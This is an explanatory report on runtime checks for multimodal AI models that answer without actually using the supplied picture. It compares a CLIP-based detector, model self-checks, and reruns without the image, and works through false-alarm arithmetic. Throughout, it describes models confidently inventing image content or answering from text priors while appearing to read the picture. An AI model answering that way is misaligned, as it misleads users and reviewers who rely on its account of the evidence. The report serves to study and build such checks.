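### Checking whether the picture fits the question

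Another approach is to ignore the explanation and check the picture before releasing an answer. Miah and colleagues built a detector for this and tested it on 19,004 samples from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video. They paired each question with the right picture, a wrong picture from the same domain, a picture from a different domain, and a black image.

The detector, TC-LIA, uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It works in four steps:

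1. CLIP converts the question into one vector and the picture into a vector for each patch.
2. At each layer of CLIP's image network, the detector finds the ten patches that best match the question and averages their similarity to it.
3. It calculates the average for the later half of the layers, the rise from the earlier half to the later half, and the slope across all layers.
4. It combines these with the overall similarity between the finished picture and question vectors.

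The final score is

$$\text{IAS}=0.50\,c+0.25\,\ell+0.15\,(\ell-e)+0.10\,m$$

where c is the overall similarity, ℓ and e are the late and early averages, and m is the slope. If the picture is relevant, some of its patches should match the question more and more closely in the later layers. A score below a threshold means that the system should withhold the answer. Simple measurements of the pixels catch blank images separately.

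The detector cut the mirage rate from between 57.3% and 75.0%, depending on the model, to 7.5%. Miah and colleagues count mirages as a share of all inputs, including the quarter with the right picture, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Without the detector, the 14 models answered 76% to 100% of the questions that came with a wrong or blank picture. The detector let through 10% of those questions.

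Most of this benefit doesn't depend on following the match through the layers. A classifier that used only the overall similarity had a mirage rate of 7.7%. A newer matching network, SigLIP, separated right from wrong pictures better than TC-LIA when both used the same blank-image filter. Miah and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that TC-LIA is the best single measure.

Blank images and images from another domain are fairly easy to catch. Wrong images from the same domain are much harder, and with chest X-rays the score did no better than chance. A larger detector, trained on the other nine domains and tested on chest X-rays, missed about a third of the wrong or blank inputs.

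That larger detector combines TC-LIA with pixel measurements, the type of picture and the model's own judgement of whether the picture fits. Its mirage rate ranged from 5.9% to 7.2% across different models. These results may be fragile, because in one comparison, a recalculation with the same features, data split and settings gave a mirage rate of 13.6% instead of 6.8%.

A check with a low mirage rate can still wrongly withhold many answers. TC-LIA misclassified 16.5% of all inputs. Mirages accounted for 7.5 percentage points of this, and other errors for the remaining 9. These other errors were mostly right pictures that it rejected, since it rarely missed blank images. Right pictures made up a quarter of the inputs, so TC-LIA may have rejected up to 36% of them. The same calculation works for the other checks, including asking a model to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank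 before it answers.

| Check | Wrong or blank pictures let through | Right pictures rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| TC-LIA alone | 10% | 36% |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 3% |
| Asking GPT-5.4 | 24% | 2% |
| Asking Gemma3-4B | 81% | 18% |
| Larger detector with Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 22% |

Asking a strong model looks like a better choice than TC-LIA when most pictures are fine. Claude Opus 4.8 let through somewhat more bad pictures than TC-LIA but rejected far fewer good ones. Asking a weak model like Gemma3-4B the same question was nearly useless. TC-LIA is fast, though. The detection steps added about 0.17 seconds to an answer that took 2.7 seconds, and TC-LIA can run before the model answers.

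No version of this check can detect whether the model used a relevant picture. TC-LIA never examines the model or its answer, so its results were identical for all 14 models. A photo of a ripe banana fits a question about the banana's colour, so the detector would let the answer "yellow" through whether the model had read the photo or relied on its text prior. The detector can also pass a relevant picture when the model answers from the wrong part of it. In the umbrella example from *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination*, the photo would pass even if the model reported the colour of the wrong person's umbrella.

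### Running the question again without the picture

A system can check whether the picture mattered by sending the model the same question with and without it and comparing the responses. Asadi and colleagues recommend this for systems in which one program coordinates several models. If the response hardly changes without the picture, the model may not have used it.

AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026) describes a heart-diagnosis system from the same Stanford group that works this way. It has three small models, one each for electrocardiograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance images. A coordinating program sends each question to the right model and then checks the response:

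1. It rephrases the question three times and compares the model's answers.
2. It asks the question without the image and flags the response if the model is similarly confident.
3. It calculates a confidence score from both comparisons. If the score is low, it declines to answer or adds a warning.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. The check is probably the reason for the 0% rate, since Asadi and colleagues say the three models on their own have mirage rates comparable to those of leading models.

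But a missing image is the easiest case for this method. If the image never arrived, the normal run and the run without the image receive the same input, so their responses should be very similar and the program should flag them. Checking that a file was attached could also catch this fault. The 0% rate is therefore much weaker evidence about the harder case, in which the model receives the right scan and ignores it.

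The rephrasing step may add little. When Miah and colleagues tested a similar method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four rephrasings, a question with the right picture scored higher than one with a wrong picture only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model can invent the same thing every time if the question strongly suggests it.

The whole procedure also needs at least four model runs per question, three with the image and one without. That may be acceptable for a small model reading a heart scan, but it would take a lot of compute for a large model that reasons at length, and it would slow down an agent that has to check every screenshot before it clicks.

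False alarms are a bigger problem, because a model that correctly reads a photo of a yellow banana gives the same answer as one that guesses.

Results from Asadi and colleagues indicate how often this could happen. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro correctly without the pictures and about 1,315 with them, so it must have answered between about 414 and 829 correctly both times. A check that withheld every unchanged answer would withhold between 31% and 63% of the model's correct answers on this benchmark. Some of those answers may have come from the text, but the comparison can't show which. MARCUS compares whole responses and confidence, which may reduce the problem, but AshleyLab's description of the system gives no false-alarm rate.

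The check can also make the opposite error and pass an answer that didn't depend on the picture. This happens if developers have trained the model to decline when there is no picture, because the refusal then differs completely from the normal answer. Replacing the picture with one that has a different correct answer avoids the problem, but each question then needs a suitable replacement.

### How many alarms are false

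How useful a check is depends heavily on how common the fault is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are ungrounded. A check that catches 90% of these and wrongly withholds 10% of the rest would withhold 45 ungrounded answers and 95 grounded ones.

| | Withheld | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Grounded | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The check withholds 140 answers, but only 45 of them (32%) are ungrounded, so a person reviewing them would find nothing wrong in about two out of three cases. Only 5 of the 860 released answers are ungrounded, a much smaller share than before the check.

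In general, if b is the share of answers that are ungrounded, s the share of those that the check catches and f the share of grounded answers that it wrongly withholds, then

$$\text{share of withheld answers that are ungrounded}=\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

If only 1% of the answers are ungrounded, the share of withheld answers that are actually ungrounded falls to 8%. If 5% are ungrounded and the check wrongly withholds only 1% of the rest, that share rises to 83%. When a fault is rare, reducing false alarms therefore helps reviewers much more than catching the last few errors.

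A detector can look more practical than it is when three quarters of the test pictures are wrong or blank. By the same arithmetic, if only 50 of 1,000 pictures were bad, TC-LIA would catch about 45 of them and might reject up to 342 good ones. Asking Claude Opus 4.8 would catch about 42 and reject at most 27 good ones. These estimates assume the same mix of blank and mismatched pictures as in the test. A hospital that mainly mixes up scans of the same kind would catch fewer with either method.

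A second check can reduce false alarms. If a slower check with the same error rates as the first runs only on the 140 withheld answers, it would flag about 40 of the 45 ungrounded answers and about 10 of the 95 grounded ones. Reviewers would then receive 50 cases instead of 140, and about 80% would be real problems. The two checks together would miss about 10 ungrounded answers instead of 5. This works only if the checks make different mistakes. Two checks that both compare answers with common knowledge would wrongly flag many of the same grounded answers, such as those that correctly describe a banana as yellow.

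### Which check suits which failure

The checks look for different faults, so the right one depends on what is most likely to go wrong.

| Failure | Most suitable check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is missing or blank | A program that checks the file and its pixels | A normal-looking picture of the wrong thing |
| The picture shows something unrelated | Asking a strong model whether the picture fits | Wrong pictures of the expected kind |
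| The scan belongs to another patient | Comparing the patient details in the records | Files with the wrong details attached |
| The model misreads or invents a detail | A different model that checks each claim against the picture | Details that both models misread |
| Misleading text in the prompt changes the answer | Running the question again without that text | Text that nobody suspects |
| The answer comes from a text prior | Changing the picture so that the correct answer changes | Questions with no suitable replacement picture |

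Reading the explanation can still help, though it isn't the best choice for any of these. It takes little effort and sometimes reveals that the answer doesn't follow from the stated reasons. An explanation that passes this check is much weaker evidence than one that fails, especially if it is long.

The last failure is the hardest to catch while a system is running. A developer can measure it before release by testing many pairs of pictures that have different correct answers. This gives a failure rate for a type of question but doesn't show which later answers are affected. Probes of a model's internal activity might eventually flag individual answers, but they need access to the model and better labels than those used so far.

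A check on an agent also has to finish before the agent acts. A hospital can hold a doubtful report until a radiologist has looked at the scan, but a car can't wait for a reviewer to confirm that there is a speed bump ahead. An agent that fills in forms could use the quick checks at every step and save the slower ones for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.
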